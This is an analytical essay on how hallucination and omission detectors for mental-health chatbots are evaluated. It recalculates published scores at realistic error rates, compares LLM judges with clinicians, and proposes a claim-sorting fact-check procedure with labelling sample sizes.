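One detector for mental-health chatbots has a published F1 score of 0.717 for finding hallucinations, several times that of the LLM judges in the same paper. But that score comes from a sample in which about half the replies contained a hallucination. In the full dataset 2% of replies do, and at that rate only about 6% of the detector's warnings would be correct.

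### The labelled replies

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) describe both the detector and the dataset in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. They labelled 4,418 chatbot replies for hallucinations and found them in 87 (1.97%). They also labelled 3,368 replies for omissions and found them in 124 (3.68%). Each label applies to a whole reply, not to a single claim.

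The paper gives an example of each kind of error. In the first, a user asks which medicine doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety. The chatbot names "Anxiolyze-500" and says over 80% of psychiatrists recommend it as the first treatment, but both the drug and the figure are made up. In the second, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or relative. Nothing in that reply is false, but it leaves out the US crisis line (988), emergency services and professional help, and doesn't ask whether the person is in immediate danger.

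Three people from different groups (clinicians, healthcare administrators, patients and caregivers) labelled each reply. If they didn't all agree, a senior expert chose the label. This should keep out careless labels, but if only a clinician noticed a subtle mistake about treatment, the label depended on the senior expert.

Hussain and colleagues also tested how well individuals could reproduce the labels. They recruited 233 people and dropped everyone with an F1 below 0.2, which left 55. Some of the people they dropped had scored 0 only because their sample contained no errors to find. The table leaves out one administrator, who has no separate score.

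| Group | People kept | F1 against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 15 | 0.667 |
| Patients | 17 | 0.623 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.556 |
| Licensed mental-health providers | 9 | 0.426 |
| Mental-health researchers | 9 | 0.406 |

Licensed clinicians agreed with the labels less than the general public did. Hussain and colleagues suggest that direct experience of mental-health problems helps people judge replies, but that doesn't explain why the general public scored highest. Chance may explain some of the gap. At a 2% error rate, someone who reads 50 replies sees one hallucination on average, so their score can depend on a handful of replies. If the gap is real, it casts doubt on the labels, because clinicians ought to be best at recognising false statements about treatment.

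### The published scores

The detector works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the user's message and the reply, and scores the reply from 1 to 10 for hallucination and for omission.
2. Given more detailed instructions, a model produces 15 further ratings. They cover contradictions, invented names, the accuracy of factual claims, hedging, tone and professional manner.
3. A conventional machine-learning classifier, trained on labelled replies, turns the 17 numbers into a verdict.

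In the second step, the model lists the factual claims in a reply and rates each one, which is a small version of decompose-then-verify. It has no external knowledge source, so the ratings depend on what it learned in training.

Hussain and colleagues compared this classifier with SelfCheckGPT and SAC3, which look for disagreement among repeated answers, and with RefChecker, which normally checks an answer against a document. They also tried three OpenAI models as judges, and a classifier that used only surface statistics such as length, punctuation and hedging words. The last column of the table shows the share of hallucinated replies, which isn't in the paper but is calculated from the other figures in each row.

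| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC3 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% at most |
| o3 as judge | 0.943 | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.09 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.936 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.15 | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.546 | 1.000 | 0.093 | 0.17 | 50% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.523 | 0.576 | 0.172 | 0.265 | 50% |
| RefChecker | 0.451 | 0.227 | 0.354 | 0.28 | 30% |
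| Surface statistics | 0.672 | 0.691 | 0.644 | 0.661 | 51% |
| Feature-based classifier | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.717 | 47% |

Here precision is the share of flagged replies that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated replies that the method flags.

GPT-4o-mini is the easiest row to check. Its precision is 1, so it raised no false alarms, and all its mistakes were hallucinations that it missed. It was wrong on 45.4% of replies and missed 90.7% of the hallucinations. The share of hallucinated replies must therefore have been 0.454 / 0.907, or 50%. With accuracy A, precision P and recall R, the general formula is

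share = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

The results aren't exact for every method, probably because the published figures are rounded averages over several rounds of testing. But rounding can't explain the gap between 50% and 3.7%, so the methods were evidently tested on different mixes of replies. Precision and F1 both fall when errors are rarer, so GPT-5 and o3 had a much harder test than the classifier did. Their 3.7% matches the dataset's omission rate, not its hallucination rate, and the paper gives no reason for this.

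The classifier's figures fit only the balanced set of 174 replies (twice 87) that the paper mentions, and the paper states that all its experiments used balanced sampling. Yet it presents 0.717 as a result under realistic conditions, with errors as rare as in the full dataset.

The same mismatch affects a second test on 994 replies from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.849, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini. The classifier's figures again imply an even mix, while GPT-4o-mini's imply 24%, the actual share in that dataset.

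Recall doesn't depend on the proportion of hallucinations in a dataset, so some of the criticism of LLM judges still holds. GPT-4o-mini missed 91% of the hallucinations in the main dataset and 98% of those in the Kaggle data. Its general-purpose instructions, which didn't mention mental health, may be part of the reason. On a balanced version of the Kaggle data, eight worked examples raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.230 to 0.516, still well below the classifier's score.

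### What the score means when errors are rare

If the classifier's precision of 0.767 and recall of 0.673 come from a sample of 87 hallucinated and 87 sound replies, it found 59 of the hallucinations. Its precision implies that it also flagged about 18 of the sound replies, a false-alarm rate of 20.4%.

Now apply those two rates to the whole dataset, which has 4,331 sound replies:

- Hallucinations found: 0.673 × 87 = 59
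- False alarms: 0.204 × 4,331 = 885
- Share of flags that are right: 59 / (59 + 885) = 6%

A reviewer would have to read 944 flagged replies to find 59 hallucinations, and would still miss 28. The same number of replies picked at random would contain about 19, so the detector is about three times better than chance. It could be useful to a team that reviews a sample of conversations each week, but it would be a poor basis for blocking replies automatically, because it would block one sound reply in five.

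The same calculation puts GPT-5 on an equal footing with the classifier.

| In the full set of 4,418 replies | Classifier | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 944 | 162 |
| Hallucinations found, of 87 | 59 | 13 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The classifier's large lead over GPT-5 in F1 disappears at the dataset's real error rate. On an even mix of replies with and without hallucinations, its F1 would be 0.717 and GPT-5's about 0.26. The classifier finds more than four times as many hallucinations as GPT-5, but a reviewer has to read almost six times as many replies to get them.

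These figures assume that both rates would stay the same on the full dataset. Hussain and colleagues could check this without paying for more labels, because they have more than 4,200 replies labelled as sound outside a balanced sample of that size.

The detector also seems to compare less well with people at the real error rate. Hussain and colleagues call it comparable to individual annotators, whose average F1 was 0.536. But some annotators were given no replies with errors, which would be very unlikely if half of their replies had contained one. If the annotators worked at something close to the real error rate, their 0.536 should be compared with the detector's F1 at that rate, about 0.11. The human average is too high because the researchers removed the lowest scorers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

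### What the classifier may be detecting

A classifier using only surface statistics reached an F1 of 0.661. These statistics contain no information about whether a drug exists, so replies with hallucinations in this dataset must tend to differ from the others in style. A classifier that has learned to detect that style could fail on a chatbot that writes differently.

F1 can also make a detector look better than it is when half the replies contain errors. Flagging every reply gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667, slightly higher than that of the surface statistics. Accuracy shows the differences more clearly, at 50% for flagging everything, 67% for the surface statistics and 75% for the full classifier. The surface statistics, which ignore meaning, therefore achieve about two-thirds of the classifier's gain over flagging everything.

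The 15 detailed ratings may add very little. In another experiment, Hussain and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 only for the probability that a reply contained a hallucination. A classifier that combined this probability with basic text statistics, such as length and word count, had an F1 of 0.727. This weakens the paper's main argument, that detection works well because the ratings are based on human expertise. Training on labelled replies may matter more than the choice of ratings.

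It is also unclear what the ratings contribute to factual checking. The most useful rating for detecting *hallucinations* was the judge's score for *omissions*. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.585, not far above chance (0.5). The classifier may partly be detecting replies that are poor in general.

In a real case from the paper, a user asked about transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression, and the chatbot's reply began "As a licensed mental health professional". The judge gave the reply 2 out of 10 for hallucination and called it mostly accurate. The classifier correctly flagged it, with a probability of 0.79, which the paper attributes to a combination of hedging and confident language. Another chatbot made the same false claim when it told a distressed user to contact a friend or a "mental health professional (like me)", but the classifier gave that reply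 a probability of 0.0005. The second reply contained more hedging, as gentle replies to distressed people often do. A simple search for claims of professional credentials might have caught both.

All these scores are also imprecise. Hussain and colleagues split their data into five parts and tested on each in turn, so each test used about 35 replies if the sample is 174. One of the strongest combinations of language model and classifier had an F1 of 0.707, with a standard deviation of 0.132 across the five parts. The researchers tried six language models and eight classifiers, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

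### Missing crisis information

Omissions were harder to detect than hallucinations. The feature-based classifier's best F1 was 0.637, with a precision of 0.660 and a recall of 0.629. It was again tested on a roughly even mix of replies with and without omissions, where flagging every reply would have given a higher F1. At the dataset's real omission rate of 3.68%, the classifier would find 78 of the 124 omissions and raise about 1,050 false alarms, so 7% of its flags would be correct.

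GPT-5 did at least as well as the classifier without being trained for the task. On a balanced set of 248 replies, it had an F1 of 0.678 as a judge and 0.700 when its instructions included two worked examples. The paper's main comparison misleadingly makes the classifier look far better. It gives GPT-5 an F1 of only 0.36, but its figures imply that about 18% of the replies had omissions, rather than half as in the balanced set.

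The scores don't show how often a detector would notice that a reply to a suicidal user lacks a crisis line, because they pool all kinds of omission. The judge's instructions define an omission as missing context, caveats, alternative perspectives or parts of an answer, and don't mention danger, emergency services or crisis lines. A judge following them might mark down a reply about sleep for leaving out a rival theory, but pass a reply to a suicidal user that fully answered the user's question without giving a crisis line.

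Crisis replies should be easier to check for missing content than most replies. A reply to someone in immediate danger must include much the same things for everybody, so clinicians can list them in advance. Noticing a missing warning about taking lithium with ibuprofen, by contrast, requires knowledge of that particular interaction.

Physicians have already written such criteria for many mental-health conversations in HealthBench, so Hussain and colleagues are wrong to state that it includes no mental-health data. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, found 610 mental-health conversations by searching all 5,000 with a language model and having clinicians review the results. They then used three LLM judges from different companies to grade 20 models against the criteria. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92.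 This suggests that a fixed list of criteria makes judges more consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that they agree with clinicians on individual replies.

### Clinicians' ratings of accuracy

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) involved many more clinicians. It used 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous users, and collected four answers to each question: the therapist's answer with the most votes and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A hundred mental-health professionals rated the answers without knowing their sources, and each answer received five ratings.

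One question was whether the statements in the answer were correct, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

| Source of answers | Average rating for factual consistency |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.52 |
| Online therapists | 2.92 |

The professionals considered the chatbots' statements more accurate than the therapists'. This doesn't mean that therapists know less, because theirs were informal forum posts written before 2022, and the question measures an overall impression, not the share of claims that a source supports. Later chatbots may do better or worse than these three.

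The raters agreed fairly well on the scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much less on which sentences were wrong. Of the 453 sentences that at least one professional marked as incorrect, only 102 were marked by two or more. Some professionals may not have copied out every sentence they disagreed with. Even so, a detector trained on one professional's labels would learn many judgements that a second hadn't made.

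Li and colleagues then asked nine language models to copy out any incorrect text from the same answers. The table shows how many of the 102 sentences each model found, calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Chatbots' errors found, of 27 | Therapists' errors found, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 6 |
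| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 4 |

Seven of the nine models missed more than 90% of the errors. GPT-5 was the only one to find more than one of the chatbots' errors, and it missed 19 of 27. Gemini 1.5 Pro found most of the therapists' errors but none of the chatbots'. It may respond to the blunt or careless tone of some forum posts and may miss the same kind of mistake in polished writing. The table counts only errors found, so a model that flagged half of every answer as wrong would score well.

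The judges' overall ratings were also too generous, and they often gave chatbot answers a perfect or nearly perfect score for factual consistency. Newer judges are somewhat stricter. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) repeated the ratings with eight models. For the therapists' answers, which the professionals had rated 2.92, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 3.44, GPT-5 gave 3.59, and the other six gave between 3.60 and 3.94. Changing the judge can therefore move an accuracy score by half a point on a four-point scale, even when the answers stay the same.

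All eight judges rated the therapists' answers below the chatbots', as the professionals had. So a judge can correctly identify the more accurate group of answers and still miss most of the individual errors, as FActScore's estimator did with biographies.

Stronger models released since Claude Opus 4.6 may catch more errors. But GPT-5.4 refuted only about a quarter of the confirmed errors in MedExpert's answers, even when it could search a medical library.

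CounselBench also includes a small test of claims about the user. Ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six kinds of failure, including unsupported assumptions, with 20 questions for each kind. Five other professionals checked the replies and found such assumptions in 15% of GPT-5's replies to the relevant questions, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 40% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. These aren't rates for ordinary conversations, because the questions were few and were designed to provoke the failure. But the result confirms that clinicians can recognise some ungrounded claims about a user, such as the claim in the earlier example that the client was ashamed. LLM judges did poorly, and the best of them had an F1 of 0.50 across all six kinds of failure.

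### Ratings that don't ask about accuracy

Other large studies of counselling replies have more ratings but no separate question about whether the statements are true. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, built MentalBench-100k from 10,000 messages with human replies, taken from three counselling datasets, and added replies from nine language models. For 1,000 of the messages, three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated all ten replies on seven qualities. The judges were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

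The quality closest to accuracy is informativeness, meaning how useful, relevant and detailed the information is. The LLM judges ranked the models on informativeness much as the experts did, with consistency scores between 0.86 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. For safety, the scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. Badawi and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are reliable for qualities such as informativeness, but that people still need to check safety.

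This advice is reasonable for comparing models, but it has little bearing on detecting errors. The researchers averaged each model's ratings over all the conversations before measuring agreement, so the scores show only whether judges and experts rank the nine models alike. A judge could match the experts' ranking perfectly and still overlook every invented drug. It might even give the reply about Anxiolyze-500, an invented drug, a high rating because the reply is specific, relevant and detailed.

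The judges may also recognise unsafe replies fairly well despite the low consistency figures for safety. The experts' average safety ratings for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, and when models are that close, small differences in judgement can change their order and so lower consistency.

The third study, *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), used two raters with psychiatric training, both co-authors of the paper. They rated 4,500 replies by nine models to 500 messages. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.11 for informativeness and 4.89 for safety.

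The paper takes these ratings as evidence of "high factual reliability". The raters were meant to consider accuracy, but they didn't score it separately or check individual claims against a source. A reply with one false sentence about a medicine could still earn a 4 for informativeness if the rest was useful. Given the high averages, these models probably didn't often write obvious nonsense, but their error rate could be 2%, as in the dataset of Hussain and colleagues, or several times higher.

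## How to check the facts in a support conversation

No single knowledge source can settle every claim in a counselling reply, so a workable check first has to sort the claims by what could show each one to be wrong. That could be something the client wrote, a medical reference, a map or directory, or nothing.

1. Split each chatbot reply into claims, with the earlier conversation in view. Turn advice into statements and keep its conditions, as MedScore does.
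2. Sort the claims by the evidence that could settle them.
3. Check each group against its own source, and label every claim supported, contradicted or without evidence.
4. Compare the reply with a short checklist that clinicians wrote in advance.
5. Report a separate figure for each kind of evidence, along with the share of claims left unscored.
6. Have people label a random sample of replies, and compare their labels with the automatic ones.

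| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's life and words | "You started this job last month" | The conversation | Similar checks, but not in counselling |
| Health | "Coffee in the evening can keep people awake" | A medical source | Mental-health answers, with poor results |
| Places and services | "The Mill Street clinic is open until eight" | Tool results | Simulated support conversations |
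| The chatbot itself | "As a licensed therapist, I..." | What its operator knows | Nothing specific |
| Comfort, opinions and unspoken feelings | "That sounds exhausting" | None, so rate it separately | Ratings of empathy and similar qualities |

The combination is a synthesis. Researchers have tested several of the parts, but those results don't show how well the whole procedure would work.

A claim that needs two kinds of evidence, such as "Coffee is the reason you can't sleep", should count as supported only if both kinds support it. Crisis lines should be grouped with places and services, because a phone number that a model produces from its training alone may be wrong or out of date.

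### Claims about the client

The closest thing to a test of the sorting step comes from Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, a method for checking a chatbot's claims turn by turn. They designed it for chatbots that answer from a supplied document. For each turn, a language model does the following:

1. It lists the claims in the turn, using the earlier conversation to fill in names and pronouns.
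2. It marks each claim as verified or unverifiable, using the document and a running list of claims from earlier turns.
3. It gives each unverifiable claim one of four labels: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope or abstention. "Out of scope" covers opinions, recommendations and personal experiences, and "abstention" covers statements such as "I don't know".
4. It adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the running list.

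The claims include things that the speaker takes for granted. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" produces one claim about the speaker's knowledge and another about embroidery.

Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from 140 conversations, none of which involved counselling. A model drafted the list of claims, which the students could edit. When the students worded a claim in nearly the same way, their labels agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83). The table shows how often GPT-5, running VISTA, gave the label the students had agreed on.

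| Label | Claims | GPT-5 gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 418 | 385 |
| Out of scope | 227 | 175 |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 140 |
| Abstention | 22 | 18 |
| Contradicted | 8 | 6 |

GPT-5 was right on 81.5% of claims, compared with 65.4% for Mistral 7B, the weakest of the eight models. When the task was only to say whether a whole turn contained anything unverified, GPT-5 was right 92.5% of the time, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 83.3%.

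GPT-5 also labelled 28 claims as contradicted, and the students agreed with only six of those labels. A support service that warned a user about every apparent contradiction would mostly raise false alarms.

Lewis and colleagues also found that the students' labels differed from the original ones on 60 of 227 turns. In 52 of these, the older dataset had marked the turn as verified and the students had not. The students found unsupported or contradicted claims in 34 of the 52, and only opinions or expressions of uncertainty in the other 18. The researchers conclude that older datasets often confused subjective content with factual correctness. The 18 turns do show this, but missed errors were almost twice as common. The researchers also acknowledge that the new instructions may have made the students stricter.

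This matters for counselling because much of what a supporter says is subjective. If annotators have no label for subjective statements such as "That must have hurt", some will mark them as true and others as hallucinations, and a detector trained on those labels will learn the same inconsistency.

VISTA would need two changes before a team could use it on support conversations. Its instructions treat recommendations as out of scope, so it could pass over advice to stop taking sertraline as soon as the client feels better. Restating advice as a claim would prevent this. VISTA's running list also stores the chatbot's own out-of-scope claims. If the chatbot tells a client that she is ashamed, that guess could go on the list and then serve as evidence when the chatbot repeats it. A list for counselling should contain only what the client has said.

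The counselling version would also need its own worked examples. When the researchers removed the examples from VISTA's instructions, accuracy on one dataset fell from 81.7% to 70.2%. Hiding the earlier conversation from the splitter lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 77.2%, and removing the running list made no difference.

To catch contradictions, the judge needs to read the conversation itself. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 500 conversations, half of which contained a turn that contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions when given only the running list and 86% when given the whole conversation. One pair of claims, that a speaker's brother lived out of town and that he lived in the city, could describe two brothers when taken out of context.

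The same thing could happen with the invented client whose sister has moved to Canada. A judge given only two short claims might assume that she has another sister nearby. The mistake is clear from the conversation, in which she says how much she misses her sister.

GPT-5 did slightly better when it read the conversation and judged the reply in one step, without splitting it into claims. Its F1 was 89.1%, compared with 86.1% for VISTA with the full conversation. A team with a strong judge could look for contradictions in one step and use splitting only for other kinds of claim. Splitting helped three of four weaker models and hurt the other. All these figures come from an even mix of conversations with and without contradictions. In ordinary use, where contradictions are rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

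### Health claims and the existing toolkits

The medical check is the weakest part of the procedure. The system that Huang and colleagues tested did poorly on mental-health answers but much better on scientific claims whose answers were mostly in its library. A support service might therefore get better results by checking answers against a small set of clinician-approved pages on the medicines and conditions its users ask about most. This is a guess based on the scientific test, and a team would have to try it.

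Existing toolkits don't solve this problem. *CounselReflect* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for auditing a support conversation after it has happened. A user uploads a transcript or turns on a browser extension, and the tool scores the conversation on up to 12 measures from dedicated software and 69 from LLM judges with written rubrics.

Two of the tool's 12 measures check facts. FActScore checks them against Wikipedia and MedScore against medical textbooks, both using a language model chosen by the user as the judge. The paper reports test results for the other measures but not for these two, because "counseling dialogues lack suitable reference-based factuality annotations". The 69 rubrics cover skills such as reflective listening and safety planning, and none assesses whether statements are true.

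Li and colleagues asked six mental-health professionals and 20 people who had used chatbots or counselling for support to rate the tool after trying it on machine-written transcripts. The groups' average trust ratings ranged from 5.0 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. These ratings are for the tool as a whole, so they don't show whether its factual scores can be trusted.

The tool's two sources also can't settle claims about the client's own life. CounselReflect includes software that labels a supporter's messages by strategy, such as giving information or reflecting feelings, but these labels aren't a reliable way to sort claims. The software chose the right strategy only 57% of the time, and one message can contain several kinds of claim.

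*CARE-MH*, the framework by Sprigler and colleagues for repeating and comparing mental-health benchmarks, uses an LLM judge to read the whole reply and give it one rating for "Factual / Clinical Consistency". The judge doesn't list claims or look anything up.

Such a rating makes it hard to tell good replies apart. On the four-point version, six of eight judges gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers a perfect average. The ten-point version spreads the scores out, but they depend on the judge. Online therapists' answers averaged 7.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 7.0 with GPT-5 and 6.1 with Claude Opus 4.6.

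CARE-MH is more useful for the parts of a reply that can't be checked against a source. It has separate ratings for empathy, reflective understanding, encouragement and respect, so a team can score comfort separately from accuracy. It also records the judge model, instructions and settings used for each result. A team that repeats its checks over time needs these records because companies withdraw old models, and a new judge can change the scores.

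### Places and services

A distressed person may want to find a quiet place, a clinic that is open tonight or a group that meets nearby. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a chatbot access to such information makes its support more reliable.

The researchers built 81 scenarios from an existing collection of emotional problems. A language model gave each scenario a plausible time, city and type of place, and a map service supplied a real location. The researchers then removed implausible results. The chatbot could use 31 tools for maps, weather, news, Wikipedia, music, Reddit and basic details such as the user's location. Another language model played the user for up to 15 turns, either as someone who responds to practical suggestions or as someone who first wants to feel heard.

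After every reply, an LLM judge checked whether its facts were grounded:

1. It decides whether the reply contains facts or advice that depend on the situation, such as a named place, an event, a time or the weather.
2. It breaks that content into small pieces.
3. It accepts a piece only if the user said it earlier or a tool returned it, allowing for reasonable rewording.
4. It marks the whole reply as hallucinated if any piece fails.

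The check ignores emotional support, personal stories and general coping advice such as keeping a journal. It also accepts vague descriptions of something a tool has found, such as "a nearby park", and common-sense details, such as the park having trees.

These exclusions keep the check from penalizing ordinary kindness, but they also make it miss some false claims. The chatbot had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI, and if it made up a story about its own divorce, the check would probably skip it as a personal story. The check might also miss a false general statement about health, since such a statement names no place, time or event. The check therefore suits claims about places and services, and the other groups of claims need separate checks.

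Sui and colleagues report three ratios. For a conversation with T replies, of which F contain factual content and H contain a hallucination:

factual content ratio = F / T

hallucination ratio = H / T

hallucination rate = H / F

If six of ten replies contain facts and three of those six fail the check, then 60% of replies contain facts, 30% of all replies fail, and 50% of the factual replies fail. The published figures are averages over conversations, so a conversation with one factual reply counts as much as one with ten. The hallucination rate leaves out conversations with no factual replies.

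The table shows four of the nine models. None of them is among today's strongest.

| Model | Factual content, no tools | Hallucination rate, no tools | Factual content, with tools | Hallucination rate, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 11% | 52% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 25% | 78% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 65% | 66% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 71% | 78% | 31% |

Tools lowered the hallucination rate for all nine models, but the improvement depended on the user. Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 71% to 13% with practical users and only from 72% to 50% with users who wanted to feel heard.

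Qwen3-8B did much better than Qwen3-235B, even though it has about 8 billion parameters and the larger model has about 235 billion. Its low rate doesn't prove that it is more accurate, because only about half of its replies contained anything the check would examine, and a factual reply can pass easily by repeating what the user has just said. For example, "You're still at the café, then" is grounded, but it doesn't show that the model can give correct facts about the area.

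A further experiment suggests that Qwen3-8B's low hallucination rate with tools depended partly on how little it said. The researchers trained the model on conversations that used tools and had passed the check. Afterwards, 64% of its replies in unfamiliar scenarios contained factual content, and its hallucination rate there was 24%. Before training, its rate with tools had been 7% across all the scenarios. The paper gives no earlier figure for the unfamiliar scenarios alone, so the higher rate may simply mean that they were harder. GPT-4o mini had the most factual content without tools and a rate of only 25%, so being specific needn't lead to a very high rate.

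Qwen3-235B's 71% can also include factual replies that were true. Suppose the user mentions being in central London and the chatbot suggests a walk in Regent's Park. The park exists and is a sensible choice, but the reply counts as hallucinated if neither the user nor a tool has mentioned it. If the chatbot looks at a map first, the same reply passes. Part of the fall from 71% to 31% may therefore come from true statements gaining a source, and we can't tell from the study how large that part is.

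The strict rule is justified because someone looking for a clinic tonight needs current information, and a model's training data can be years old. But a team should call the result a rate of untraceable statements, not false ones. A traceable statement can also be false, for example if the map lists a clinic that has closed.

Sui and colleagues also report that tools improved the quality of support for most models. That result partly depends on the grounding check, because the simulated user was told to express doubt when the check flagged a reply, and the quality judge then relied mainly on the user's reactions.

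The paper's appendix compares the check with human labels on 150 replies and reports a precision of 0.895, an F1 of 0.823 and a kappa of 0.699. These figures fit the following counts, which aren't in the paper.

| | People saw a hallucination | People saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Check flagged the reply | 51 | 6 |
| Check passed the reply | 16 | 77 |

This is good for an automatic check, though it missed about a quarter of the hallucinations. The three annotators each labelled a different 50 replies, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed. They also followed the same written rules as the judge, so their labels show that the judge applied the rules much as people do, but they don't show that the flagged statements were false.

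In this sample, 67 of 150 replies (45%) contained a hallucination. If only 2% did, and the check's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 18% of the replies it flagged would contain one.

### The reply about the client's sister, scored again

The invented client can't keep up with her new job, drinks coffee in the evening and misses her sister, who has moved to Canada. Checking the chatbot's reply against an encyclopedia alone gave a score of either 33% or 100%, but sorting the reply's six claims gives a more useful result.

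| Evidence | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Overwhelmed, new job, sister nearby | 2 of 3 supported, 1 contradicted |
| Medical source | Coffee, poor sleep | 2 of 2 supported |
| Tool results | None | No score |
| Left unscored | Ashamed | 1 of 6 claims (17%) |

"Overwhelmed" is in the conversation group because the client's words imply it, while nothing she wrote implies shame. If the annotators also considered "overwhelmed" a guess, the conversation score would fall to 1 of 2 and the unscored share would rise to 2 of 6. A team should decide how to classify such cases in its guidelines before it compares two chatbots.

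Combining the five scored claims would give 80%, a respectable score that hides the one mistake likely to hurt her. The report should quote the contradicted claim so that readers can see what went wrong. Over many replies, adding up the claims in each group is better than averaging the percentages, because a single reply may contain only one or two claims from a group.

The guess about shame still needs a rating for tact, because the chatbot stated it as a fact.

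Finding omissions requires the checklist. For a message like hers, a clinician might ask for two points: that evening coffee could be making things worse, and that she could talk to her manager or a doctor if the trouble continues. The reply mentions the coffee but doesn't suggest talking to anyone, so it scores 1 out of 2. This checklist is also invented, and another clinician might choose different points.

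Crisis points should apply only when they are relevant to the message. If she had mentioned suicidal thoughts, the list would include asking about immediate danger and giving a crisis line that works where she lives. A reply that misses either should fail, whatever its other scores, in line with the cap Jiang and colleagues recommend for medical answers.

### How many replies people have to label

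People have to check some of the replies by hand, and this takes a lot of work because errors are rare. At the 2% error rate in Hussain and colleagues' dataset, more than a third of 50-reply samples would contain no hallucinations.

For a random sample, a standard formula gives the approximate number of labels needed to measure a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

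To measure an error rate of 2% to within one percentage point, a team has to label about 750 replies (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01²). Measuring a detector's recall takes far more, because recall depends only on the replies that contain errors. If the detector finds about half of those, measuring its recall to within ten percentage points takes 96 replies with errors. At an error rate of 2%, the team has to label about 4,800 replies to find that many.

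| Aim | Errors needed | Replies to label at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one error | 1 | 149 |
| The error rate, to within 1 point | About 15 | About 750 |
| A detector's recall, to within 10 points | About 96 | About 4,800 |
| A detector's recall, to within 5 points | About 384 | About 19,200 |

If people check 149 replies and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%. VISTA's labels included only eight contradicted claims, even though the researchers had added conversations that seemed likely to contain contradictions. GPT-5 recognised six of the eight, but with so few examples, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

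Precision takes less work to measure than recall. A team can label about 100 of the replies that a detector flags and estimate the share of correct flags to within about ten percentage points. To estimate how many errors the detector missed, the team also needs to label a random sample of the replies that the detector passed.

Planting errors is another way to reduce labelling. Someone changes facts in accurate replies, such as the sister's country or the last digit of a helpline number, and the team counts how many of the changes the detector finds. Planting a hundred errors takes far less work than labelling 4,800 items, but planted errors may be easier to spot than chatbots' own mistakes, so the result is best treated as an optimistic estimate of recall.

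All these numbers assume that the replies are independent. Replies from the same conversation often repeat the same mistake, so it is safer to take one reply from each of many conversations. At least two people should label part of the sample separately, because a larger sample won't help much if the labellers disagree about what counts as an error.
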